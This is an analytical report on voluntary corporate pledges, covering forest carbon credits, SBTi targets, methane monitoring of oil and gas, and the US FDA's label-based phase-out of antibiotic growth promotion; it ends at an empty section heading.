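West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, tested whether projects at 26 sites in six countries had reduced deforestation as much as they claimed. They estimated what would have happened at each site without the project by using a "synthetic control", a combination of project-free areas with a similar history of forest loss. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. According to a summary by ClimatePartner, a company that sells credits, 6.2 percent of the 89 million expected credits, or about 5.5 million, are likely to represent real savings.

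Verra, which sets the rules for many of these credits, called the work "patently unreliable" and said it had ignored social and economic causes of deforestation. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) added that the sample was too small, because there were 93 registered projects and the researchers had left out two of their 26.

The first objection has some merit, because a new road can threaten one forest and spare another that used to resemble it. But Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* points out that a control area whose past deforestation closely matched a project's should reflect such pressures, whatever they are, as long as the past is a guide to the future. The sample can't show how all 93 projects performed, but it is large enough to cast doubt on how developers made their forecasts. Robert Nasi of the forest research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF, who took no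 part in the study or in Verra's review, told Mongabay (*REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds*, 2023) that no such prediction is perfect but that existing methods were "even less correct". Verra has since cut the crediting period in its forest rules from ten years to six.

The broadest test also covers other kinds of credit. For *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues searched almost 65,000 papers for studies that compared projects with a credible control group or other benchmark. The 14 they found covered 2,346 projects and almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. Less than 16 percent of these credits represented real reductions.

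| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No significant reduction |

Probst and colleagues blame rules that let developers choose favourable data and sell credits for things they would have done anyway. Their average may not hold for the four fifths of credits that nobody has tested in this way. West co-wrote both the review and the forest study, so the two are not fully independent. Still, the figures are low enough that a buyer can't assume a credit offsets a full tonne. If the firm in the earlier example bought 40 credits for its last 40 tonnes, it could call itself carbon neutral, but at the average rate it would have offset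 about 6 tonnes.

Neither version of SBTi's standard lets companies count offsets towards their targets. The new version also excludes any reduction "derived from hypothetical scenarios", a description that fits forest credits. It offers separate recognition to companies that pay for credits or other climate projects on top of their own cuts. Companies that don't seek SBTi's approval can still subtract offsets from their emissions.

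### Stricter and looser at once

| Rule | Version 1.3.1 (in force) | Version 2.0 (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Can be a past year | Most recent year with complete data |
| Scopes 1 and 2 | One combined target allowed | Separate targets |
| Scope 3 target | If scope 3 exceeds 40% of the total | All larger companies, with exclusions |
| Offsets towards targets | Not allowed | Not allowed |
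| Net-zero target | Mandatory | Optional |
| Check on results | None | Assessment at the end of each five-year cycle |

The last row may matter most, because until now SBTi has approved targets without verifying whether companies reached them, which made it easy for companies to drop a target quietly. Under the new standard, an SBTi-recognised body will assess each company's results, and larger companies must also have their figures independently checked. The change in the net-zero row looks like a clear weakening, though SBTi points out that companies could already have short-term targets approved under separate criteria without a net-zero target.

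The standard for passing the assessment is less clear. Companies now pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis". One that falls short can set new targets and stay in the programme if it shows that it used the means available and tried to overcome the obstacles. SBTi has yet to publish the minimum progress it will accept. Its chair, Francesco Starace, writes in the foreword that companies set targets in good faith and then ran into suppliers they could not control and technologies that were not ready. That is often true, but a company usually knows far more about its obstacles than an assessor does, so it can blame them when it misses a target it could have met.

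Hans and Mooldijk welcome the transition plans and the new checks, but they worry that companies can now choose from so many methods that SBTi's approval will no longer separate ambitious companies from those that do the minimum. SBTi would then be recruiting companies more than setting a standard. Recruitment has some value, since a strict standard changes little if few companies adopt it. But Shein carries the same label as its rival H&M, which has promised renewable electricity throughout its supply chain, so investors and customers who rely on the label can't easily reward the better pledge.

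Even specialists have trouble interpreting companies' emissions accounts. The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which regularly reviews large companies' climate plans, once estimated that those companies were on course to cut their emissions to 30 percent below the 2019 level. A year later, its researchers could not update the estimate, partly because the companies' accounting was too confusing and misleading, according to Eco-Business' *Misleading accounting practices and irregular disclosures*.

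## Checking methane pledges from the air and from space

Outsiders can check a methane pledge more directly than most climate targets, because leaking methane forms a plume that cameras, aircraft and satellites can detect. Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, escapes from wells, pipelines, tanks and coal mines. It stays in the atmosphere for only about 12 years, but over 20 years it has about 80 times the warming effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide. Companies can often sell the gas they stop from escaping, so methane pledges should be among the cheapest climate pledges to keep.

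### What oil and gas companies have promised

In 2018 the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group that now has 12 large companies, promised to bring its members' average methane intensity below 0.25 percent by 2025 and aimed for 0.20 percent. It reported reaching 0.20 percent well before the deadline. Since 2015 the World Bank has run a separate pledge to end routine flaring by 2030. Flaring burns off gas that a company does not sell, but some methane escapes unburned.

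At the UN climate summit in 2023, more than 50 companies launched the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter. They aim for near-zero methane emissions from production and no routine flaring by 2030. According to TotalEnergies' *COP30* (2025), the Charter had 55 signatories in November 2025, and they produced about 40 percent of the world's oil.

OGCI calculates methane intensity as

methane emitted by the production sites that members operate ÷ natural gas they sell.

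The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, divides methane emissions by the energy in both the oil and the gas. Suppose a company sells 1 million tonnes of gas, plus oil containing the same amount of energy, and emits 4,000 tonnes of methane. Its intensity is 0.4 percent by OGCI's formula, which counts only the gas, and 0.2 percent by the IEA's, so figures from the two formulas can't be compared directly.

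OGCI's formula also leaves out sites that a member partly owns but does not operate. International oil companies get roughly half of their production from such sites, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026). Most of these companies exclude them from their methane targets.

### Why companies miss large leaks

Companies have traditionally estimated their methane emissions without measuring them. An engineer counts the valves, pumps, tanks and compressors, multiplies each count by a standard emission factor (the average amount such a part releases in an hour) and by the hours of operation, and adds up the results. This works reasonably well for equipment that leaks a little all the time, but badly when a few faults release most of the gas.

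A hypothetical company with 500 well sites applies a standard factor of 1 kilogram of methane an hour to each and reports 500 kilograms an hour. But at five of the sites a valve has stuck open or a flare has gone out, and each of these sites releases 200 kilograms an hour. The true total is 1,495 kilograms an hour, almost three times the reported figure. Better factors would help only if they were based on measurements from enough sites, because an inspector who visits 20 of the 500 at random has a better than 80 percent chance of missing all five large leaks.

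Methane leaks are uneven. The IEA cites a study of low-producing wells that found no emissions at more than half of the sites, while the top 10 percent of sources released about 90 percent of the methane. Large leaks are also intermittent. In a study using GHGSat satellites, coal sites were emitting 47 percent of the time and oil and gas sites only about 15 percent, so a single visit to an oil or gas site would usually miss a large leak. A company can therefore underestimate its methane emissions without being dishonest, although it also has little reason to look for leaks that would raise its figure.

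### What each instrument can detect

| Instrument | Smallest leak it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld cameras and ground sensors | From 0.1 kg an hour for the most sensitive | Cover few sites; routine surveys can miss large releases from vents and flares |
| Aircraft | Smaller than satellites can detect | Record only the hours when they fly |
| Tanager-1, a satellite that finds single plumes | About 100 kg an hour | Covers only selected areas |
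| Land-imaging satellites such as Landsat and Sentinel-2 | About 1,000 kg an hour | Miss most medium-sized leaks |
| TROPOMI, a wide-view satellite instrument | About 5,000 kg an hour | Too coarse to separate neighbouring sites |

At the hypothetical company, TROPOMI would miss all five large leaks even though it covers the whole world every day. Tanager-1 would probably detect them if it passed over on a clear day. No satellite would detect anything at the other 495 sites.

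Methane is also hard to measure by satellite through cloud or over snow, mountains and open sea. The IEA has little measured data for Venezuela, which is often cloudy, or for many parts of Russia. Coverage is best in the Middle East, Australia and parts of North America and Central Asia, so a map of detected leaks partly reflects where skies are clear.

Satellites are better at finding leaks than at measuring them. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, describe a test published in Nature in which satellites detected leaks with 92 to 100 percent accuracy on clear days. But when other researchers released known amounts of methane at five sites, the results from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground instruments differed by up to a factor of ten. Outsiders can therefore show fairly reliably that a company has a large leak,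 but would struggle to show that its methane intensity is 0.3 percent rather than 0.2 percent.

### What the surveys found

The largest aerial study so far is probably *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, which Sherwin and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They combined measurements from 15 campaigns in six American regions that together accounted for 52 percent of the country's onshore oil production and 29 percent of its gas. Aircraft can't detect the smallest leaks, so the researchers estimated those with simulations.

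Methane emissions ranged from 0.75 percent of gas production in a gas-rich region to 9.63 percent in a fast-growing oil region. The highest figure is partly due to that region producing mainly oil, which leaves little gas to divide the emissions by. This does not explain why the average, weighted by production, was 2.95 percent, roughly three times the government's national estimate. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2 percent of well sites released at least half of all well-site methane.

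A later campaign covered more of the country. Between June and October 2023, an aircraft carrying the MethaneAIR instrument made more than 30 flights over 12 basins that produce about 70 percent of American onshore oil and gas. The researchers estimated that these basins emit close to 8 million tonnes of methane a year.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group, put the same kind of instrument into orbit on MethaneSAT in March 2024. The satellite was meant to measure total methane emissions from a whole basin, filling the gap between wide-view instruments and those that find single plumes. It failed in June 2025, after covering basins in 16 countries that produce about a third of the world's oil and gas.

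The IEA reports that its estimates agree closely with MethaneSAT's in the ten countries where the satellite covered at least a quarter of production. This agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because the IEA revised its estimates for several countries, including Algeria and China, to fit the new data. Its earlier estimates already matched for Egypt, Iran, Mexico and the United States. MethaneSAT's short life shows that outside monitoring can depend on a single satellite and on someone paying to replace it.

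Researchers still disagree about how much of the methane comes from very large leaks. An aerial study of New Mexico's part of the Permian Basin attributed about half of all emissions to such leaks (range 37 to 73 percent). A study using continuous sensors at 940 sites in seven American basins found that they accounted for only 10 to 20 percent, and that most of the methane escaped at less than 100 kilograms an hour. The two studies covered different places, and companies that install continuous sensors may be more careful than average. If the lower figure is closer to the truth in most places, most of the methane would still escape even if companies fixed every leak that satellites detect.

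### What the Gold Standard certifies

The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs, tries to replace standard factors with measurements. Its members report at five levels:

1. One total for an entire asset or country.
2. Totals for a few broad categories of emissions, based on standard factors.
3. Separate figures for each type of equipment, still based on standard factors.
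4. Figures for each type of equipment based on measurements or detailed calculations specific to the company.
5. Level 4 figures that the company has compared with measurements of whole sites.

Level 5 matters most because it can reveal leaks that nobody thought to count. If a company's equipment figures for a site add up to 40 kilograms an hour but a drone flying around the site measures 100, the company has to look for the other 60.

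A company earns the Gold Standard by measuring and reporting all its significant emissions at both equipment and site level. It has three years from joining to do this for the sites it operates and five years for those it does not, so the scheme covers the joint ventures that OGCI's formula leaves out. UNEP also recognises companies that are on track as "Gold Standard Pathway", a label that a casual reader could easily confuse with the Gold Standard itself.

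OGMP's Gold Standard certifies how well a company measures its methane, so a company with high emissions or unrepaired leaks can earn it by reporting its emissions properly. That company may then look worse than a rival that still estimates its emissions with standard factors. OGMP expects its members to set targets, but the award depends on their reporting.

OGMP's members account for about 40 percent of the world's oil and gas production. Only 16 percent of world production had reached Level 5 in 2025, and the IEA expects that share to reach about 30 percent by 2030 on current plans. Private schemes also certify gas as produced with low methane emissions. They covered about 7.5 percent of world gas output in 2024, mostly in North America, but some don't require measurements.

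### Do signatories do better?

Companies that sign methane pledges publish more about their emissions than companies that don't. IEA, UNEP and EDF's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025) gave 116 large oil and gas companies a score out of 25. Charter signatories averaged about 12 points and the others about 6. OGMP members averaged 14.8, over 8 points more than non-members, and OGCI members averaged about 19.

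But the scores measure what companies publish, not what they emit. They are also partly circular, because the assessors assumed that every Charter signatory had the Charter's targets. Only about 70 percent of signatories repeated those targets in their own publications, and the targets account for most of the signatories' lead. OGMP members also earned some points for taking part, although they did better on the other measures too.

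On average, companies earned 66 percent of the available points for their targets, but only 18 percent for their plans to meet them and 21 percent for disclosure. No company earned full marks for reporting what it spends on cutting methane. The assessors think companies are probably doing more than they publish, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check unpublished work.

Even a real difference in emissions between signatories and non-signatories would not show that signing had caused it. Equinor, the top scorer with 23 points, is based in Norway, which has restricted flaring by law for over 50 years. Among the low scorers, the national oil companies of Turkmenistan and Venezuela publish no sustainability reports, and their countries have by far the highest methane intensities in the world. A fairer test would compare measured emissions from signatories and non-signatories in the same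 basin, where geology, prices and laws are similar.

### More promises and no fewer emissions

The IEA estimates that fossil fuel operations released 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025: 45 million from oil, 43 million from coal and 36 million from gas. It found no sign of a decline, although companies with near-zero methane commitments now produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, up from less than 20 percent in 2021.

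Average methane emissions per unit of oil and gas produced have fallen by around 10 percent since 2019, but rising output has cancelled out the gain. Most of the coal industry has not committed to tracking or reducing its methane.

The Charter's targets are not due until 2030, so flat emissions in 2025 don't prove that its signatories have failed, but the pace is discouraging. The IEA puts average intensity at about 1 percent and thinks existing technology could bring it below 0.2 percent. Reaching 0.2 percent by 2030 would require an 80 percent cut in five years, compared with 10 percent over the previous six. Signatories may be moving faster than the average, since about half of production comes from companies without such a commitment.

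According to the IEA, companies could avoid more than 35 million tonnes of methane emissions a year at no net cost at 2025 energy prices, because selling the captured gas would pay for the work. High costs are therefore not a good explanation for the slow pace. Many companies don't act, partly because managers underestimate their leaks or prefer to spend the money on bigger projects. A pledge can also fail if nobody in the company is responsible for collecting the savings. The firm that owns the leaking equipment may not own the gas, so it would pay for the repair while another firm benefited.

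Company pledges are also hard to separate from government goals. Less than 10 percent of world production is subject only to voluntary industry pledges. Most of the rest is in countries that have joined the Global Methane Pledge, under which 159 countries and the EU aim to cut methane from all human activities by 30 percent between 2020 and 2030. Governments have been slow to act on that promise too, and policies now in place would cut oil and gas methane by only around 20 percent by 2030.

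### Alerts without answers

UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System uses more than 35 satellite instruments to find large leaks and notifies the government of the country concerned. In 2025 only about 12 percent of its notifications received a response. UNEP counts a notification as answered when someone sends back information about the leak, whether or not anyone fixes it, so this figure overstates how often notifications lead to repairs.

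The response rate depends heavily on whether the government has named a contact point, usually an official in a ministry or the national oil company, to receive the alerts. In countries with a contact point, nearly a third of the leaking sites get a response. In the 14 countries that received alerts without naming anyone, the rate is 2 percent, and nine of them have never responded.

A named contact helps because an alert otherwise goes to the country's representative at UNEP, who may not know which company runs the well. But governments that name a contact are probably the ones that already want to act, so appointing an official elsewhere might achieve less than these figures suggest. Even if every country matched the response rate of those that have a contact, the overall rate would still be only about a third. UNEP wants 80 percent by 2030, a level that only 10 countries had reached by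 June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen respond to nearly every alert.

Some alerts lead to repairs. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). The five most recent accounted for 125,000 tonnes of methane. The IEA estimates that prompt action on every alert in 2025 would have prevented about 6 million tonnes, a worthwhile reduction but only about 5 percent of total methane emissions from fossil fuels.

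Alerts sent to companies do somewhat better. Carbon Mapper, the non-profit behind the Tanager data, sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies with very large leaks in 13 American states, and about half responded. Its chief executive, Riley Duren, told Colman and colleagues that states use different incentives and punishments and that many lack staff.

Satellites have greatly raised the chance of detection, but this changes little without a duty to respond. Under Becker's condition for keeping a pledge, the chance of detection only matters if a penalty follows. Publicity could serve as a penalty, but it is a weak one when the company is little known and its buyers don't ask about methane.

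Regulation has helped keep methane emissions low in Norway. The country banned non-emergency flaring in 1971, long before satellites could monitor compliance, and added a tax on venting and flaring in 2015. It now has the lowest methane intensity of any oil and gas producer. If every country matched that intensity, methane emissions from oil and gas would fall by more than 90 percent. Norway is rich and well governed, however, so the same laws might not work as well elsewhere.

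### American and European rules in retreat

In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency required oil and gas companies to find and repair leaks. Under its rules, approved outside groups could also report leaks of at least 100 kilograms an hour, about the size that the Tanager-1 satellite can detect, and the operator had to investigate.

The Trump administration has since extended several compliance deadlines to January 2027, and Congress has postponed a charge on wasted methane until 2034. On October 27, 2026, the EPA proposed to weaken the rules themselves. President Trump said he was "officially terminating" them and would save consumers and producers $45 billion, but the EPA has yet to finalize its proposal. Colman and colleagues reported that the agency was also poised to remove penalties for very large leaks.

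The EPA's proposal would greatly reduce inspections and equipment upgrades at wells that produce very little, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Proposal Guts Methane Pollution Rule* (2026). The Center, which opposes the change, says these wells release around half of the industry's methane. The IEA estimates that they release 1 to 4 million tonnes a year, or up to a third of emissions from onshore production. Small producers reasonably complain that inspections cost them more relative to their earnings. But large companies often sell ageing wells to small ones, so with an exemption, the rules would stop covering a well's leaks once it was sold.

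The EU's methane regulation took effect in August 2024. It requires companies in the EU to measure their emissions, repair leaks and limit venting and flaring. From January 1, 2027, importers were also due to show that foreign producers monitor their methane to an equivalent standard. In November 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone this requirement to January 1, 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). They also moved the start of methane intensity reporting for importers and EU producers from August 2028 to August 2030.

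Parliament approved the deal on November 26 by 341 votes to 224, The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026). The deal then needed only formal endorsement by the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

Importers had warned that they might not find enough compliant gas while conflict in the Middle East was disrupting supplies. The European Commission had said that the rules posed no risk to energy security, yet it proposed a one-year delay itself. Jutta Paulus, a German Green member of the Parliament, argued that studies had found enough compliant gas to supply the EU twice over, and that leaks make gas scarcer. She is right about leaks in the long run, but repairs take time, and gas that producers might capture next year won't help buyers who need it this winter.

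The delay affects the part of the law that could have covered the most methane. In 2024 the oil and gas that the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and China imported accounted for 15 million tonnes of methane, compared with 5 million from production and infrastructure within their borders. Even a strict import rule could cut emissions less than hoped, because exporters could send their cleanest gas to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

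## A voluntary change that became binding: ending antibiotic growth promotion on US farms

Between 2013 and 2017, American drug makers kept a voluntary pledge to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics used in animal feed and water. The label change made it illegal to feed animals the drugs for that purpose, even for farmers who had made no pledge. By contrast, a company that ignores its methane pledge usually breaks no law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for animals as well as people, could have tried to order the label change, and had started to do so in 1977.

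### Forty years without a hearing

The FDA first approved antibiotics in feed in 1951. In 1972 its task force concluded that low doses favour resistant bacteria, which animals can pass on to people. In 1977 the agency decided that manufacturers had failed to show that low doses of penicillin and tetracyclines in feed were safe. It published notices offering the manufacturers a hearing, the first legal step towards withdrawing its approval. The notices covered low doses used to prevent disease as well as those used to promote growth.

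The hearings never took place. The Second Circuit's *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014), an appeals court ruling, describes how congressional committees paid for another study, hinted that the FDA should wait for it, and in 1981 told the agency to hold off until more research was done. In 1983 the FDA refused the industry's request to drop the notices, but it left them on hold for another 28 years.

Campaign groups petitioned the FDA in 1999 and 2005 and sued it in 2011. Later that year the FDA rejected the petitions and withdrew the notices. It said it would have to proceed drug by drug, which would take many years, and that working with the industry was a better use of its resources. A district court ordered the FDA to hold the hearings anyway, but in July 2014 the appeals court reversed that order, two to one.

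The judges disagreed about what "finds" means in the law, which requires the FDA to withdraw its approval of a drug if it finds, after offering a hearing, that the drug is not shown to be safe. Under the majority's reading, a finding comes at the end of a hearing, so the agency has no duty to act if it never holds one. Chief Judge Katzmann, who dissented, saw "a certain irony" in the FDA complaining about slow hearings after 37 years of delay. *Antibiotics in Animal Feed and Thin Statutory Interpretation* (2014), a commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, also accused the court of sanctioning "egregious agency delay".

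The FDA did have some reason to fear the formal process for withdrawing a drug's approval. In 2000 it opened a case to end the use of one antibiotic, enrofloxacin, in poultry, and it did not withdraw approval until 2005. Five years is a long time for a single drug, but the agency had already waited much longer than that.

### How a label change became law

The FDA set out its voluntary plan in two documents. Guidance 209, from April 2012, said that farmers should use medically important antibiotics only to protect animal health, and only with a veterinarian's involvement. Guidance 213, or FDA's *New Animal Drugs and New Animal Drug Combination Products* (2013), asked drug companies to put these principles into practice:

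1. Within three months, each company would tell the FDA whether it intended to take part.
2. Within three years, it would delete claims such as "increased rate of weight gain" from its labels. It did not need to submit new safety data to do this.
3. It would also stop selling the drugs over the counter. Farmers would need a prescription for drugs in water and a similar order, called a veterinary feed directive, for drugs in feed.
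4. Federal law forbids any use of medicated feed that is not on the label, even on a veterinarian's orders. Once the growth claim was gone, feeding the drug for growth was therefore illegal.
5. Makers of generic copies would generally have to change their labels too, normally within 60 days of hearing from the FDA, or risk suspension of their approval.

Existing law on animal feed made this pledge harder to abandon or undercut than the cigarette advertising code. Lorillard could resign from the code and advertise as it liked, but a drug maker that gave up a growth claim would need the FDA's approval to get it back. A generic rival also could not keep the claim and take that company's customers.

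The plan still depended on every original manufacturer agreeing, since farmers could have switched to the products of any that refused. The two main trade associations committed to it on March 10, 2014, and by March 26 the FDA had written commitments from 25 of the 26 companies, according to Agri-Pulse's *FDA says all but one animal drug company commit to antibiotic strategy* (2014). *FDA secures full industry engagement on antimicrobial resistance strategy* (2014), a notice from the American Association of Swine Veterinarians, reported that the last company had joined by June 30.

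By January 3, 2017, companies had changed or withdrawn every affected product, according to Food Safety News' *Drug Companies Delete Growth Uses From Animal Drug Labels* (2017). *Medically Important Antimicrobials in Food-Producing Animals After 1 January 2017*, a summary by FDA staff, reports that of 292 approvals, companies gave up 84, moved 93 to prescription and 115 to feed directives. They removed growth claims from all 31 approvals that had them.

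### Why the companies agreed

Every company did what it promised, almost exactly on time, which is rare for a voluntary pledge. The low cost probably helped. Growth claims appeared on only a small share of the products, and companies could keep selling the same drugs to prevent disease. The industry's view, according to an Iowa Farm Bureau article (2014), was that most of the antibiotics already went to treating, controlling and preventing disease.

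The companies also had reason to fear stricter action by the FDA, which had said it would consider further steps if progress was inadequate after three years. That was a mild threat from an agency that had put off its own hearings since 1977, but the lawsuit made it more serious. All 26 companies signed up while the district court's order was still under appeal. If the appeal had failed, the FDA would have had to start proceedings against penicillin and tetracyclines in feed, including some uses for disease prevention.

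The FDA used the companies' promises in court. On March 27 and July 1, 2014, each time the day after the latest sign-ups, it wrote to the appeals judges about the industry's cooperation. The judges said they gave these assurances no weight. Still, the voluntary plan was the FDA's main reason for refusing to hold hearings, much as the British government had used the tobacco companies' offer against Nabarro's bill.

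### What happened to sales

The drug companies kept their promise to introduce new labels. The goal was for farmers to use fewer antibiotics so that resistance would spread more slowly, and progress towards that goal has been much less impressive.

Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals peaked in 2015 at about 9.7 million kilograms. By 2017 they had fallen by nearly half, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024*. They rose 9 percent in 2018 and then stayed fairly level, according to *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In 2023 they were 6.1 million kilograms, 37 percent below the peak. In 2024 they rose 16 percent to 7.1 million kilograms, which the FDA puts at 27 percent below the peak.

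The choice of baseline matters here too. Sales are still substantially lower than in 2015, but they have risen by roughly a quarter since 2017, the first year under the new labels. The new labels seem to have produced, or at least coincided with, a single large drop rather than the start of a lasting decline.

Sales also have to be compared with the number of animals. If sales stay the same while the national herd shrinks by 10 percent, sales per animal rise by 11 percent. Something like this has happened with cattle, whose numbers have fallen in recent years. *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), by the campaign group Farm Forward, divides the FDA's sales figures by the agency's estimates of the animals' total weight.

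| Animal | Share of 2024 sales | Sold per kg of animal, 2016 | Sold per kg of animal, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 43% | 193.4 mg | 169.1 mg | −13% |
| Cattle | 41% | 74.4 mg | 61.6 mg | −17% |
| Turkeys | 11% | 223.5 mg | 255.0 mg | +14% |
| Chickens | 4% | 20.4 mg | 9.2 mg | −55% |

The FDA warns against using these figures to compare species, but the trend within each species is informative. Chickens show by far the largest fall, which pressure from restaurants and meat companies could also explain. But that pressure can't explain much of the national decline, because based on these figures, chickens accounted for less than a tenth of sales even in 2016.

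Whether antibiotic sales for pigs have fallen or risen depends heavily on the starting year. Sales per kilogram of pig were lower in 2024 than in 2016, but total sales for pigs rose 32.6 percent between 2017 and 2023, before the latest jump.

### The jump in 2024

The poultry industry blames the rise in antibiotic sales on avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. Antibiotics don't kill viruses, but farmers use them to treat the bacterial infections that follow. FDA's *Questions and Answers* also mentions bird flu, which has infected dairy cattle as well as poultry. The industry's explanation is a plausible partial one for turkeys, since sales per kilogram rose by a third in one year. In CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*, Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, a campaign group, doubted that the virus could account for a rise of almost 80 percent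 for chickens.

Going by each species' share of sales in the two years, pigs and cattle accounted for roughly three quarters of the national increase, so a poultry virus can't explain most of it. Bovine Veterinarian's *FDA Report Shows 16% Increase in Livestock Antimicrobial Sales in 2024*, a trade article for livestock vets, attributes the rise to greater disease pressure but acknowledges that sales data cannot identify the cause.

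Sales are also an imperfect measure of use, as both the FDA and producers point out. Farmers may buy drugs that they never use or that they keep for a later year. If farms used 100 tonnes of a drug every year but bought 100 tonnes in the first year, 116 in the second and 84 in the third, sales would rise by 16 percent and then fall by 28 percent.

Stockpiling could therefore explain some of the jump in 2024, but hardly the lack of any decline since 2017. The figures for 2025 should help settle this, but as of November 2026 the latest available were still those for 2024.

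The United States has no national system for recording how or why farmers use antibiotics. But a veterinary feed directive already states the kind of animal, the amount of drug in the feed and the reason for giving it. If the FDA collected these directives, it could see how much medicated feed went to animals that were not yet sick.

Resistance is even harder to link to the new labels. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that drug-resistant bacteria and fungi kill 50,800 Americans a year, but that total also reflects how doctors prescribe. Individual outbreaks give clearer evidence that farms contribute. From 2017 to 2019, a resistant strain of salmonella linked to raw turkey made 358 people ill. About half of the bacteria tested carried genes linked to resistance to ampicillin, which is a penicillin, one of the main types of drug sold for turkeys. The strain may well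 have become resistant before the labels changed.

### Growth promotion under another name

Guidance 213 ended growth promotion but allowed farmers to keep giving antibiotics to healthy animals to prevent disease. For example, a pig farmer who had been adding a low dose of an antibiotic to feed to make pigs gain weight faster could, after January 2017, ask a veterinarian to authorise the same drug to prevent pneumonia. If the approved doses overlapped, the pigs could keep eating the same feed and gaining the same extra weight.

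The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and advocacy organisation, had warned in *New FDA Policies on Antibiotic Use in Food Animal Production* that low-dose use could "change on paper but persist in practice". Later in 2014, it counted 83 labels on which disease prevention overlapped with growth promotion (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2014). That count left out labels for the "maintenance of weight gains" in animals exposed to respiratory disease, because the FDA classed this use as prevention. Companies could still sell antibiotics for that purpose in 2026.

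The FDA defends preventive use of antibiotics on the grounds that it can be good medicine. Cattle stressed by transport are more likely to fall ill, and a parasite can leave chickens prone to a serious bacterial gut disease. Under the guidance, a veterinarian should consider whether the drug works against a specific disease, whether these particular animals are at risk and whether there is a reasonable alternative. The FDA would not accept giving drugs to healthy animals without any sign of such a risk.

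These conditions leave a lot to the veterinarian's judgement. The FDA lists poor ventilation among the factors that raise the risk of disease, so a badly run barn can help justify the drug. A strict veterinarian would tell the farmer to fix the fans first, but one who depends on the farmer's business may be reluctant.

Farmers are unlikely to have relabeled all their growth promotion as disease prevention, because antibiotic sales fell by a third between 2016 and 2017. Some probably decided the drugs were not worth a veterinarian's fee. But without records of why farmers give antibiotics, nobody can say how much of the old use continued as prevention.

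Many farms manage without routine antibiotic use. According to Earthjustice's *Citizen Petition to the Food & Drug Administration to Protect Public Health*, a Department of Agriculture survey found that over half of cattle feedlots, including more than 30 percent of the largest, put no antibiotics in feed. Those feedlots may buy healthier calves, so others might find it harder to do the same. The petition also cites European farms that remain profitable with much less medication.

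### Drugs without a time limit

A preventive drug can also stay in the feed for a long time. Nearly 30 percent of the medically important antibiotics used in American cows, pigs and poultry have at least one approved use with no time limit, according to CIDRAP's *FDA issues new guidance on antibiotic use in food-producing animals*. Most are old products that the FDA approved without requiring companies to determine how long an animal needed the drug.

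In Guidance 213, the FDA asked companies to set a fixed duration for any new medical use they added. It could have asked the same for existing uses, but left them alone. In September 2016 it announced that it would address those next. It then consulted, paid for studies and published a concept paper before issuing its final recommendations in February 2026. Companies have about three years to change their labels, so some products may lack a duration limit until 2029.

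The new recommendations, Guidance 273, are again voluntary and cover more than 100 drugs (FDA, 2026). In *Defining Durations of Use for Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs* (2026), the FDA asks companies to state a typical range of durations for each use and a maximum for a single course. It also asks them not to write "feed until market weight" or set an age limit at or above the usual slaughter age. Once a maximum is on the label, feeding the drug for longer will be illegal, for the same reason that feeding it for growth became illegal.

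The effect will therefore depend on the maximum duration that each company proposes and the FDA accepts. Campaign groups asked for a default limit of 21 days, with longer periods only for companies that supplied evidence on safety and effectiveness. The FDA did not adopt this limit, although its own 2003 guidance had recommended against more than 21 days of use for drugs with a medium or high risk of causing resistance.

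Cattle farmers use the antibiotic tylosin to prevent liver abscesses, sometimes for as long as 100 days. Tylosin belongs to the same class as azithromycin, which doctors prescribe to people, and bacteria that become resistant to one may resist the other. A 21-day limit would cut a 100-day course by 79 percent. A 100-day limit would add a duration to the label without changing how farmers use the drug.

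Roach expects little effect, because companies are to base the limits on what the animals need rather than on the risk to people. This is slightly unfair to the FDA, which says it wants to minimise exposure in order to slow resistance. But its criteria for the maximum concern the course of the disease and the veterinarian's flexibility, so a long limit could easily satisfy them. Gail Hansen, a veterinary consultant, also criticised the guidance for still allowing drugs to be used for disease prevention, though she thought it might help veterinarians stop a drug early when it isn't working.

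### Back to the powers of 1977

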